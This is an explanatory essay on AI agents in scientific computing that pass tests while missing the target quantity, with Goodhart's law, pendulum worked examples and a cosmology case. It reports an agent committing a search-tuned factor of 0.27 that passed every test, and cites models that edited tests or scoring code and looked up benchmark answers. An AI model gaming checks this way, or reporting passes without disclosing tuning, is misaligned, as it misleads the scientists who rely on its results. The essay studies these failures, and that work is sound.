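# Passing the metric while missing the target quantity in AI scientific work

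## Target quantities, proxies and calibrated patches

AI systems now do scientific work by writing and running programs, for instance when they rebuild a simulation code in a new programming language or fit a model to measurements. The scientist who sets the task wants a particular answer, such as how well a new battery material conducts lithium ions. Because nobody knows that answer yet, the scientist and the AI system check each attempt against something they can measure, such as whether the program passes its tests or how closely a curve follows the data points. This often works well. It goes wrong when a program passes only because a search adjusted a number with no physical meaning until it did, since the output may then be wrong everywhere that nobody checked.

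### How an agent works

The system doing the work is usually an agent, a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the results in a loop. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for one such agent, describes how it handles a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it bases the next edit on the new error message. An agent can take dozens of these actions in a row before a person looks at any of the work.

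Writing a scientific program with Claude Code may take days and many sessions. Each new session starts without the earlier conversation, so only saved notes and the code itself carry over. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which an agent spent a few days writing a program that predicts the statistical pattern of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent kept a progress file for recording finished tasks, accuracy figures and failed approaches. Without a record of the failures, later sessions would try the same approaches again. Mishra-Sharma, who is not a specialist in this kind of program, supervised loosely and sometimes checked progress by phone.

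Mishra-Sharma writes that long autonomous work of this kind depends crucially on the agent having a way to tell whether it is making progress. The same signal can also decide when the work stops. One technique in the article sends the agent back to the task each time it declares itself finished, up to 20 times, until it states that the code meets a specified accuracy. A number that satisfies the signal for a bad reason therefore ends the work just as a correct one would. The agent may also record the task as finished in the progress file, and an agent reading that file in a later session has no particular reason to reopen it.

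### Target quantities and proxies

The target quantity is what the scientist wants to know or compute. It can be a single number, like the conductivity of a material. A simulation code has a more demanding target, a prediction that holds for any input the theory covers. Statisticians call the target quantity the "estimand", and *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research methods, urges researchers to define it precisely and without reference to any statistical model. Likewise, a target quantity in AI scientific work should be defined as, for example, "the conductivity of this material at room temperature" rather than "the value this program prints".

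A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the target quantity to guide or judge the work. Science needs proxies because measuring the target directly is slow and expensive. How slow depends on the field. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares mathematics with the search for new materials. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation on a candidate material takes hours and gives only a proxy for the material's stability. Making the material can take months, and the measurement then needs interpreting before it counts as evidence. An agent that edits its code every few minutes cannot wait that long for feedback on each edit.

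For scientific software the usual proxy is the oracle test. It compares the output of the new code with that of a reference code, an established program whose output people accept as correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the general technique under the name "differential tests": run the candidate and a trusted reference on the same inputs, then compare. If $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the two outputs for an input $x$, the new code passes when

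$$\frac{|f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{ref}}(x)|}{|f_{\text{ref}}(x)|} \le \varepsilon$$

for every $x$ in the test set, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Mishra-Sharma set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, because the two standard programs in that field, CLASS and CAMB, typically agree with each other to about that level.

The weak spot in this definition is the phrase "in the test set", because the target quantity concerns every input the theory covers, not just the ones somebody chose to test. Sometimes the only input tested is the fiducial point, the standard set of values at which people usually run and test a calculation. In cosmology it would be one agreed set of values for the amount of matter in the universe, its rate of expansion and so on. For a while Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its code at a single fiducial point, which left it far less able to catch bugs. The code eventually agreed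 with CLASS to better than 1% across its various outputs, but not to an acceptable accuracy in every regime. A regime is a range of conditions within which the same effects dominate, so good agreement in one regime is weak evidence of agreement in another. For example, water's stickiness controls its flow when it creeps through a narrow pipe, but turbulence does when it rushes through a wide one.

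Three other proxies come up often. Goodness of fit measures how closely a model's curve follows the data, commonly by adding up the squared gaps between them. Average error is the typical size of a model's prediction errors on a set of cases with known answers. A benchmark score is the result on a fixed collection of problems, used as a proxy for an ability. A model can score well without having that ability. Bisht and colleagues cite models that reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays.

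### Free parameters and calibrated patches

Nearly every scientific model contains free parameters, which are numbers that the theory leaves open and scientists set by comparison with data. They are legitimate as long as each stands for an identified effect. A calibrated patch, or fudge factor, can look identical when written down, but it is a number or formula that corresponds to nothing in the theory and that someone has tuned until the model satisfies the proxy.

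Suppose a driver wants a formula for the time from the front door to the desk. The office is 30 kilometres away and the car travels at a steady 60 kilometres an hour, so the formula gives 30 minutes, but the journey actually takes 36. The driver could correct the formula by adding six minutes for parking and walking from the car, or by multiplying the driving time by 1.2. Both corrections give 36 minutes, so repeating the trip at the same speed can't distinguish them.

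The two formulas give different answers for a longer trip. For a destination 120 kilometres away with similar parking, the first gives 126 minutes and the second 144. They also differ for a very short trip, which still ends with six minutes of parking and walking even when the distance is almost zero, while the multiplied formula gives almost no time at all. Testing the very short trip is a limiting-case check, which involves setting an input or a parameter to an extreme value where the right answer is known and seeing whether the formula or code gives it.

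The added six minutes have a mechanism behind them, meaning a physical or causal account of why the result comes out as it does. The driver can time the parking and the walk with a stopwatch, without using the total commute time. The factor 1.2 has no such mechanism here, although a multiplier can have one. If roadworks had held the car to 50 kilometres an hour, the drive itself would have taken 36 minutes, so 1.2 would have been a legitimate correction for slow traffic on that road and the added six minutes would have been the patch. A number is a free parameter rather than a patch if it represents an identified effect, and the commute time alone cannot show whether it does.

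The harm a patch does depends on the target quantity. Someone who only drives to this office loses nothing by multiplying by 1.2. The patch becomes a problem when the formula is given to somebody else as a general account of travel times, and in science the target usually is general. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a case from cosmology in which an agent multiplied one term of a formula by 0.27. The agent had found this value by search, and it corresponds to no quantity in the theory, but the code passed every test. The same calculation also contains free parameters, but each of those absorbs a specific physical effect.

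### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure becomes less reliable once it serves as a target. According to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, it first appeared in a paper on British monetary policy that Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post that is apparently a copy of Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, explains that central banks had begun to use the money supply as an intermediate target for controlling inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked. The post describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation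 and no deeper analysis.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the law's original wording, in which an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Parker's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, quotes a shorter version by Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern's version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, and McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Taken literally, her version is too strong for scientific software, where oracle tests catch many errors even while an agent is working to pass them, so it is safer to read "ceases to be a good measure" as "becomes less reliable".

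The measure also fails differently in the monetary case than in the software one. Banks and their customers react to a target because it affects their interests. A reference code returns the same output however many times an agent compares against it, so the pressure comes entirely from the agent, which makes repeated edits and keeps only those that improve the score.

In AI systems, meeting a scoring criterion without achieving what it was meant to measure is usually called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their definition does not depend on intent. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses the term similarly and gives unit tests, small automatic checks on parts of a program, as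 an example of a proxy for working code. Nguyen classes the factor of 0.27 as specification gaming, a closely related term, because the agent sacrificed correct physics to reduce the test error.

Other writers use "reward hacking" to mean something more deliberate. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes systems that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task setup. When METR's staff asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so misunderstanding the request does not explain the behaviour. The rate of reward hacking varies a good deal with the model, the task and which of these meanings a study adopts.

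### Bugs, patches and cheats

Tests can catch an ordinary bug because it arises independently of them, so each well-chosen test has a fair chance of exposing it, though a bug that no test touches can slip through. In Nguyen's project, the agent once laid out the entries of a matrix row by row where the convention it had to match ran column by column. The test-and-revise loop handled errors of this sort as intended. The oracle test showed a clear numerical discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate values with the reference until it found the mistake, then corrected the transcription. A calibrated patch, however, exists because it makes the tests pass, so rerunning them gives no further evidence that the code is correct.

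A calibrated patch does not require intent to deceive. The tuned number is visible in the code, and the agent may present it as a sincere fix. Human scientists have made such patches for as long as they have fitted models to data.

Models sometimes cheat openly instead of doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, summarises reports from evaluators who caught models changing the tests or scoring code, or obtaining the answer used for checking. In one report, Scale AI found that models with internet search looked up the answers to benchmark questions. Performance fell by about 15% after Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

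The border between patching and cheating is not sharp. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, sorts reward hacking in software tasks into several behaviours, including copying a known fix, tampering with the tests, and "visible-test overfitting". The last covers code specialised to the tests that the agent can see, down to their sample inputs and expected outputs. A calibrated patch in a physics code belongs near this category, but so does a program that stores the expected answers and prints them, which most people would call cheating. A study that uses such a list and reports a single rate of "reward hacking" can therefore mix cases with very different causes.

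Copying and tampering tend to leave traces in the record of the agent's actions, such as a download or an edited test file, and an evaluator can block the website or lock the file. Checking the record and restricting access don't help against a tuned coefficient, which the agent can find with legitimate tools and unmodified tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about software in general, that inspecting an agent's transcript cannot make up for a test suite that accepts wrong behaviour. The discussion below focuses mainly on calibrated patches and includes open cheating where studies count the two together.

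## Theory: why a passing score does not establish the right answer

A patched code's error at untested inputs depends on how the missing physics varies with the input. A pendulum is a good worked example because its period has an exact formula.

### A pendulum code with one test

A pendulum's period is the time it takes to swing across and back. For a pendulum of length $L$ the usual textbook formula is

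$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This only holds for small swings. Gravity pulls the pendulum back in proportion to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical, but the derivation of the formula replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. At 60° the actual pull is 17% weaker than that, so a wide swing takes longer than the formula gives.

The exact period depends on the amplitude $\theta_0$, the largest angle that the pendulum reaches:

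$$T = \frac{T_0}{M(1,\ \cos(\theta_0/2))}.$$

Here $M$ is the arithmetic-geometric mean, which is computed by repeatedly replacing two numbers with their average and the square root of their product until the two match. For an amplitude of 60°, the starting numbers are 1 and 0.8660. One round gives 0.9330 and 0.9306, and the next gives 0.9318 for both. Dividing 1 by 0.9318 gives 1.073, so the true period is 1.073 times the small-swing value.

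Suppose an agent writes code that computes a pendulum's period with the small-swing formula, and the only test checks that the output is within 1% of the true period at an amplitude of 60°. The code fails because its answer is 6.8% too low. The agent then multiplies the formula by 1.073, and the code passes.

| Amplitude | True period divided by $T_0$ | Error before the patch | Error after the patch |
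|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | −0.2% | +7.1% |
| 30° | 1.017 | −1.7% | +5.5% |
| 60° | 1.073 | −6.8% | 0 |
| 90° | 1.180 | −15.3% | −9.1% |
| 120° | 1.373 | −27.2% | −21.8% |

The patch makes the code more accurate at wide amplitudes, though not nearly enough. Below about 43° it makes the code less accurate, including at small swings, where the original formula was almost perfect.

The same arithmetic works for any model. Let $t(x)$ be the true answer at input $x$ and $m(x)$ the model's answer, and let $x_0$ be the test point. The factor that passes the test exactly is $t(x_0)/m(x_0)$, so the relative error of the patched model at any other input is

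$$e(x) = \frac{t(x_0)}{m(x_0)}\cdot\frac{m(x)}{t(x)} - 1.$$

At 120° the error is 1.073/1.373 − 1, or −22%. The error is zero wherever the ratio of truth to model is the same as at the test point. For the pendulum, this ratio depends on the amplitude and not on the length, so the patch would pass a thousand tests on pendulums of different lengths if all were released at 60°. A test at an amplitude below about 56° or above about 64° would expose the patch. Between those amplitudes, the error stays within 1%.

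### Searching for a pass

An agent can find a passing factor without knowing the true ratio. If it tries every value from 1.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.01, 1.07 and 1.08 pass and the other 99 fail, but neither passing factor makes the code right in general. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection on a proxy in this form, where someone who cannot observe the goal sets a threshold and accepts every state whose proxy score reaches it. In the pendulum search, the states are the candidate factors, the proxy is closeness to the reference at 60°, and the threshold is the tolerance.

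A pass is good evidence only if wrong formulas rarely pass. Suppose a formula is as likely to be right as wrong before the test, a right one always passes, and a wrong one has a 2% chance of passing by luck. After a pass, the odds that the formula is right are 50 to 1. But if the agent can tune a factor until the test passes, a wrong formula always passes too, and the odds stay even. The score is the same in both cases, so anyone judging it needs to know how the agent reached it.

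More test points help, but extra adjustable numbers can offset them. No constant factor passes at both 10° and 60° with a 1% tolerance, because the two amplitudes need factors 7% apart. The agent could instead let the factor increase linearly with the amplitude. With two numbers to adjust, it can match both test points exactly, but the code's predictions are still 5.5% too low at 90° and 16% too low at 120°.

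### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose an agent ranks candidate battery materials by a computed score $U$, which is the true value $V$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. A material can reach the top of the ranking because it is good or because its error happened to be favourable, and usually both contributed. If $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent normal variables with mean zero, the expected true value of a material with score $u$ is its score times the covariance of $U$ and $V$, divided by the variance of $U$. Independence makes that covariance equal to $\sigma_V^2$, so

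$$E[V \mid U=u] = u\cdot\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If true values have a standard deviation of 4 and errors have a standard deviation of 3, true values account for 16/25 of the variance in scores. A material that scores 10 above average therefore has an expected true value only 6.4 above average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayesian statistics. The two claims are compatible, because a scientist who knows both variances can correct the estimate from 10 to 6.4 but still can't tell which of the top materials had scores inflated by error.

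The correction depends on how the errors are distributed and whether they are correlated with the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent. With the same variances, a score of 10 then gives an expected true value of 5.9 if the correlation is +0.5, and 7.7 if it is −0.5. The shape of the error distribution matters more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors with a power-law distribution, in which huge values are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. If the errors have a thicker tail than the true values, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the expected true value falls towards zero as the score threshold rises. This could happen with a simulation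 that occasionally breaks down and returns an absurdly high number, so that its worst failures rank highest.

Regressional failure does not describe the pendulum patch well, because the test at 60° contains no noise. The agent chose the factor to cancel the error at that angle, so discounting the test score by any amount would not reveal the 22% error at 120°.

Extremal failure occurs when selection moves a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. In one, a simplified model was accurate enough in the region where people built it, for instance a low-degree polynomial whose missing higher terms were small there. The small-swing formula is a model of this sort, since the full period is a series:

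$$\frac{T}{T_0} = 1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta_0^4}{3072} + \dots$$

with $\theta_0$ in radians. In the other, the process itself changes, as when a pendulum gets enough speed to go over the top and no longer swings back at all. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure describes what happens to the patched code later, when somebody runs it at 120°. The difference is that the scientist's choice of input, rather than further optimisation of the score, takes the code out of its range.

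Causal failure happens when someone acts on the proxy without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative. A system that learns to reward length then gets longer answers with no gain in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a more direct version, metric manipulation, in which a teacher changes the grades and the pupils learn nothing more. Metric manipulation is the closest match to how the patch passes. Normally a code agrees with the reference because its physics is right, but the factor of 1.073 produces the agreement directly and leaves the physics unchanged.

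Adversarial failure involves another actor with its own goals, who need not be hostile. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed scheme in colonial India that paid for dead cobras and led people to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this effect, a regulator rewards an agent for a measure, and the agent changes a quantity that the regulator had treated as constant. A scientist who tells an AI agent to make the tests pass creates the same situation. The formula contained an unwritten factor of 1 that nobody thought of as adjustable, and the agent changed it. The patch therefore counts as causal or adversarial depending on whether one treats the scientist and the agent as one actor or two.

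### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the functions rank in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the robot gets credit only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one, although it can score them equally. If it gets credit only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two clean. Roughly, omissions are harmless when everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included. A test suite for a general scientific code rarely meets that standard, because the untested inputs usually matter far more in total than any one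 tested input.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers policies that may choose actions at random. If two reward functions are both non-constant and never rank two such policies in opposite orders, they must rank all policies identically. The proof is simplest when policies can also depend on past events. It starts with one policy that is best by both measures and one that is worst by both, and mixes them by letting a weighted coin decide at the start which to follow. Suppose a third policy scores the same on the proxy as a mixture with a 70% chance of following the best policy, but the same on the true reward as a mixture with a 40% chance. A 55% mixture then scores lower than the third policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward. To avoid such reversals, the two percentages must match for every policy, so the two rankings are identical. The same conclusion holds for policies that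 depend only on the current state, and when only policies that score close to the best are considered.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is a proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs an extra condition, though it describes the omission as minor. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and these points must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes the policies ranks them in order along the line, from one end or the other, so two such rewards give either the same ranking or opposite ones.

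These results give some reason for caution about software tests, but they have limits. The programs an agent can write within a fixed length form a finite set, so the stronger theorem does not apply to them directly. The theorem for finite sets shows that some safe proxy exists, but that is no reason to think a particular test suite is one. The pendulum test is hackable for someone who mostly needs small swings, because the patched code scores better on it than the original but is worse for that purpose. Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. A reversal may exist among programs that the agent never tries.

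### What a record of test results can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a training method in which an automatic checker, the verifier, accepts or rejects a model's answers, and training makes accepted answers more likely. They prove that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the checker has accepted wrong answers, even when the record includes every question, answer and verdict, as well as the model's internal parameters.

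The proof compares a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the training runs in the same way and leaves the same record. Any monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both. A further theorem shows that no adjustment to the training based on the record alone can be certain to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers, because the record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong.

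How far the theorem applies to scientific code depends on its assumptions. It assumes a fixed checker, so it covers repeated use of the test at 60° but not the addition of one at 120°. It also assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer. Tests against a reference code can break this assumption, since the reference may have a bug or two correct programs may differ by more than the tolerance. Breaking it doesn't make detection possible, because it only adds more ways for the verdicts to be misleading. The theorem is about training and the patch came from a search, but this difference matters little because the argument doesn't depend on how the answers were produced.

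The theorem's most important assumption is that any subset of the accepted answers might be the correct ones. In physics, theory rules out most such subsets in advance. A period formula that doesn't approach $T_0$ as the swing shrinks is wrong even if it passes every test, and a physicist can see this by reading the code. Nguyen rejected the factor of 0.27 in the cosmology code on similar grounds. The theorem therefore limits what we can learn from test results, but it doesn't address what a reader who knows the subject can find.

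Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The setup made it easy to pass with a wrong answer, since each question came with a hint that had the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, and about 30% of the demonstrations in the model's initial training were wrong answers that passed the checker. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

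Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the stronger claim that any optimised AI agent will neglect the qualities its evaluation leaves out. In their model, the agent divides limited effort among separate qualities, each of which improves only with the effort spent on it. They accept that the neglect lessens when effort on one quality also improves another. In scientific code that overlap can be almost total. One line with the exact pendulum formula gives the right period at every amplitude, so an agent that finds it has no reason to neglect accuracy at 120° in favour of accuracy at 60°. Whether the agent patches the code depends more on whether it finds the factor or the formula first than on how it divides its effort.

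### Model discrepancy

Statisticians who work with computer simulations met the same problem when they fitted models to measurements. Suppose someone measures the strength of gravity by timing a pendulum that swings out to 60° and fitting $g$ in the small-swing formula. The fit returns 8.52 metres per second squared, when the true value is about 9.81. The formula leaves out the effect of wide swings, and $g$ is the only adjustable number, so the fit lowers $g$ to match the longer period. Unlike the factor of 1.073, the fitted number is labelled as a known physical quantity, so it can pass for a correct measurement.

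The difference between reality and a simulation run with its best or true parameter values is the model discrepancy. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes each measurement as

$$z_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the simulator with parameter $\theta$, $\delta$ is the discrepancy and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error. An ordinary fit leaves out $\delta$, and $\theta$ then absorbs part of it.

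O'Hagan's example is a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. Its true efficiency at low effort is 0.65, but friction and other losses reduce the output to $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. The simulator uses a straight line, $\beta x$. With unlimited data, the best-fitting $\beta$ is 0.605 if the efforts range from 0.1 to 2, 0.565 from 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 from 2 to 6. Collecting more data within a range makes the error harder to notice. From 0.1 to 4, a fit to 11 measurements gave 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. A fit to 91 measurements gave 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which put the true value more than six standard deviations away instead of three.

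The wrong value also predicts better than the right one. At an effort of 4, the machine's true output is 2.17. The straight line predicts 2.26 with the fitted value of 0.565, but 2.60 with the true efficiency of 0.65. An agent that judges its work by the fit would have to accept a much worse score to report the correct efficiency. A benchmark task in *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) has a similar problem. The simulator lacks a glued joint that the heated sample contains, and its best fit looks nearly perfect but gives a thermal conductivity 12% too low.

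In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed including the discrepancy in the fit as an unknown smooth curve, modelled with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan tested this approach on a simple machine in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). It predicted correctly within the range of the data, but it recovered the true parameter only when they also supplied realistic prior information about the discrepancy, in this case that losses are zero at zero effort and grow from there. Even perfect data cannot separate $\theta$ from $\delta$, because for any value of $\theta$ some curve $\delta$ makes up the difference exactly.

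Statisticians disagree about what such a fit should estimate. *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) criticises Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach because the parameter value being estimated depends on the kind of curve assumed for the discrepancy. Tuo and Wu instead define the target as the value that minimises the squared difference between model and reality. This gives a definite answer, but for the machine with efforts from 0.1 to 4 it is 0.565, which is a sensible target for predictions in that range but the wrong one for estimating the efficiency.

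### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory gains more support from data it predicted than from data it was built to fit (accommodation). Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, link the difference to overfitting, where a theory follows accidental features of the data. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. A successful prediction then matters partly because it is evidence that the scientist did so.

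The dispute also depends on what counts as a prediction. Dellsén (2025) writes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that the early literature commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the theory came before the data. On that view, a reimplemented code's agreement with the reference could almost never count as a prediction, because the reference code usually existed first. A more useful criterion is whether the data played a part in building the theory. Agreement with the reference at 90° would then count as a prediction if the agent never saw that value or adjusted anything because of it.

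Overfitting explains only part of the pendulum case. All the data come from one amplitude, and the patched formula's factor ignores amplitude. Overfitting usually involves a model flexible enough to follow noise, but this formula has one adjustable number and the data have no noise. The usual safeguards are a simpler model and a check on data held back from the fit. The formula is already simple, and held-back data would not help if they came from other pendulums released at 60°.

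The distinction also affects how scientists should report results. *State of the field* (2013), a survey of the debate, discusses a scientist who presents data she had already gathered as something her theory predicted. It quotes the philosopher Gardner, who compared this to fabricating experimental results. An agent that reports "all tests pass" without mentioning that it tuned a coefficient to those tests gives the reader a similar false impression. Disclosing the tuning lets the reader judge how much evidence the pass provides.

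### All useful models contain tuned parameters

One objection to this argument is that science would be impossible without tuning. Climate models cannot follow individual clouds, so modellers represent the clouds' combined effect with formulas and adjust the coefficients to match observations. An effective field theory describes large-scale physics and uses a series of terms with adjustable coefficients to represent the small-scale physics it leaves out. If tuning a number discredited a model, scientists would have to reject both.

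The reply is that some tuned numbers have much better support than others. A tuned parameter is legitimate to the extent that it meets these criteria:

- It stands for an effect that someone can name and that the rest of the model leaves out.
- Theory determines where it enters the formula and how its influence changes with the inputs.
- Evidence other than the test used to set it, such as a separate measurement or data from different conditions, supports about the same value.
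- The modeller states the range in which it should hold and how large the remaining error could be.

Theory requires the correction to vanish as the swing shrinks, which a constant factor of 1.073 does not do. The agent could call the factor a "wide-swing correction", which would be accurate at 60°, but the name would not fix this problem. A better formula is $T_0(1 + a\,\theta_0^2)$. It gives $T_0$ for tiny swings, and it has no term proportional to $\theta_0$ because a swing to the left takes as long as one to the right. Tuning $a$ to the same single test at 60° gives 0.0667. The resulting period is 0.01% too high at 10°, 1.3% too low at 90° and 5.8% too low at 120°, compared with errors of 7%, 9% and 22% for the constant factor.

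The tuned value of $a$, 0.0667, is still 7% higher than the theoretical value of 1/16, or 0.0625, because it also accounts for the later terms of the series. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values matter in themselves, from tuning parameters, which only need to make the model fit reality better. By that standard, 0.0667 is a good tuning parameter for moderate swings but a biased estimate of the physical coefficient.

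Effective field theories resemble the formula with $a$. Their coefficients belong to a controlled expansion, as Nguyen notes, so theory indicates how fast the neglected terms grow. Climate models are a harder case. Their cloud coefficients represent real processes, but modellers set them largely from the recent climate and then use them for a warmer one, where the best values may differ. The objection therefore succeeds against any rule that bans tuning outright, but it does not justify using a number that fails most of the criteria.

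### When the number itself is the target

Another objection is that some scientists only want accurate predictions. In protein structure prediction, a model predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, and experimenters can check the prediction by determining the structure. If the predicted positions are right, it hardly matters whether the model represents the forces that fold the protein, and a score based on those positions seems impossible to exploit.

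This is largely correct for the proteins in the test. Statistics can extend it to other proteins if the test cases are a random sample of the cases where people will use the model and nobody tuned the model against them. If a model then gets 300 out of 300 test cases right, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect run. This inference requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The same reasoning would support the patched pendulum code for a user whose pendulums all swing at about 60°.

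Both conditions can fail. Experimenters have determined the structures of some kinds of protein far more often than others, so the known structures are not a random sample of all proteins. Developers who compare many versions of a model on the same test set are also selecting on it, much as the agent did when it searched for a factor. A good average score can also hide large errors in individual cases, especially because scoring by squared error favours predictions close to the average. The target may also change after the test. For example, a biologist might use the model to predict how a mutation affects a protein's stability, which the structure score did not measure.

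## A cosmology code that passed its tests with a made-up factor

The factor of 0.27 comes from CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. In April 2026 Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code while it wrote the program over 12 working days and 57 sessions, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. The agent had to reproduce the results of CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation. It worked in JAX, a programming framework that can also compute derivatives, which measure how each output changes when an input changes. Cosmologists want these derivatives because a fit to a galaxy survey adjusts many parameters at once, and the derivatives speed it up by showing which way to move each one.

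CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, which Mishra-Sharma described. CLAX reproduces CLASS, the program that CLASS-PT extends. The CLAX agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. Mishra-Sharma reports no calibrated patch, even from the period when the agent tested at only one fiducial set of cosmological parameters. In Nguyen's project, the agent committed a calibrated patch even though the tests covered several sets of parameters from the start and the supervisor knew the physics.

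### What the program calculates

A power spectrum measures how unevenly matter is spread at each scale. Cosmologists label the scale by a wavenumber $k$, which is smaller for larger structures. CLAX-PT computes nine spectra. Three describe real space, meaning where things actually are. One of these is for matter (most of it invisible dark matter), one is for galaxies, and one is for how closely galaxies follow the matter.

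The other six, three for matter and three for galaxies, describe clustering in redshift space, which uses apparent positions. Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe. The galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift, so the galaxy appears nearer or farther than it is, but its position on the sky stays the same. Clustering in redshift space therefore depends on direction as well as scale. Cosmologists summarise this dependence in three curves called multipoles. The monopole is the average over all directions, the quadrupole measures how much clustering along the line of sight differs from clustering across it, and the hexadecapole picks up a finer angular pattern.

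All nine spectra contain a small ripple. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs about 150 megaparsecs (490 million light years) apart, and this preferred separation appears in a power spectrum as a series of wiggles. Surveys use the feature as a ruler for cosmic distances, so its exact shape matters.

The ripple has faded since then. *Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space* (Ivanov and Sibiryakov, 2018) explains that large-scale flows of matter have moved some pairs of galaxies closer together and others farther apart, which blurs the preferred separation. The blurring is worse along the line of sight, because there the galaxies' velocities also distort their apparent separations.

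To put this in a formula, split the spectrum into a smooth part $P_{\text{nw}}$ ("no wiggles") and a wiggly part $P_{\text{w}}$. In real space the flows multiply the wiggly part by $e^{-k^2\Sigma^2}$, where $\Sigma^2$ measures how far they typically move things. In redshift space, a galaxy that has drifted some distance along the line of sight appears to have moved by an extra $f$ times that distance, where $f$ is the rate at which cosmic structure is growing. The total shift is $1+f$ times the drift, and since the exponent contains the square of the distance, the damping exponent is $(1+f)^2$ times as large along the line of sight as across it. The full expression, which CLASS-PT uses, is

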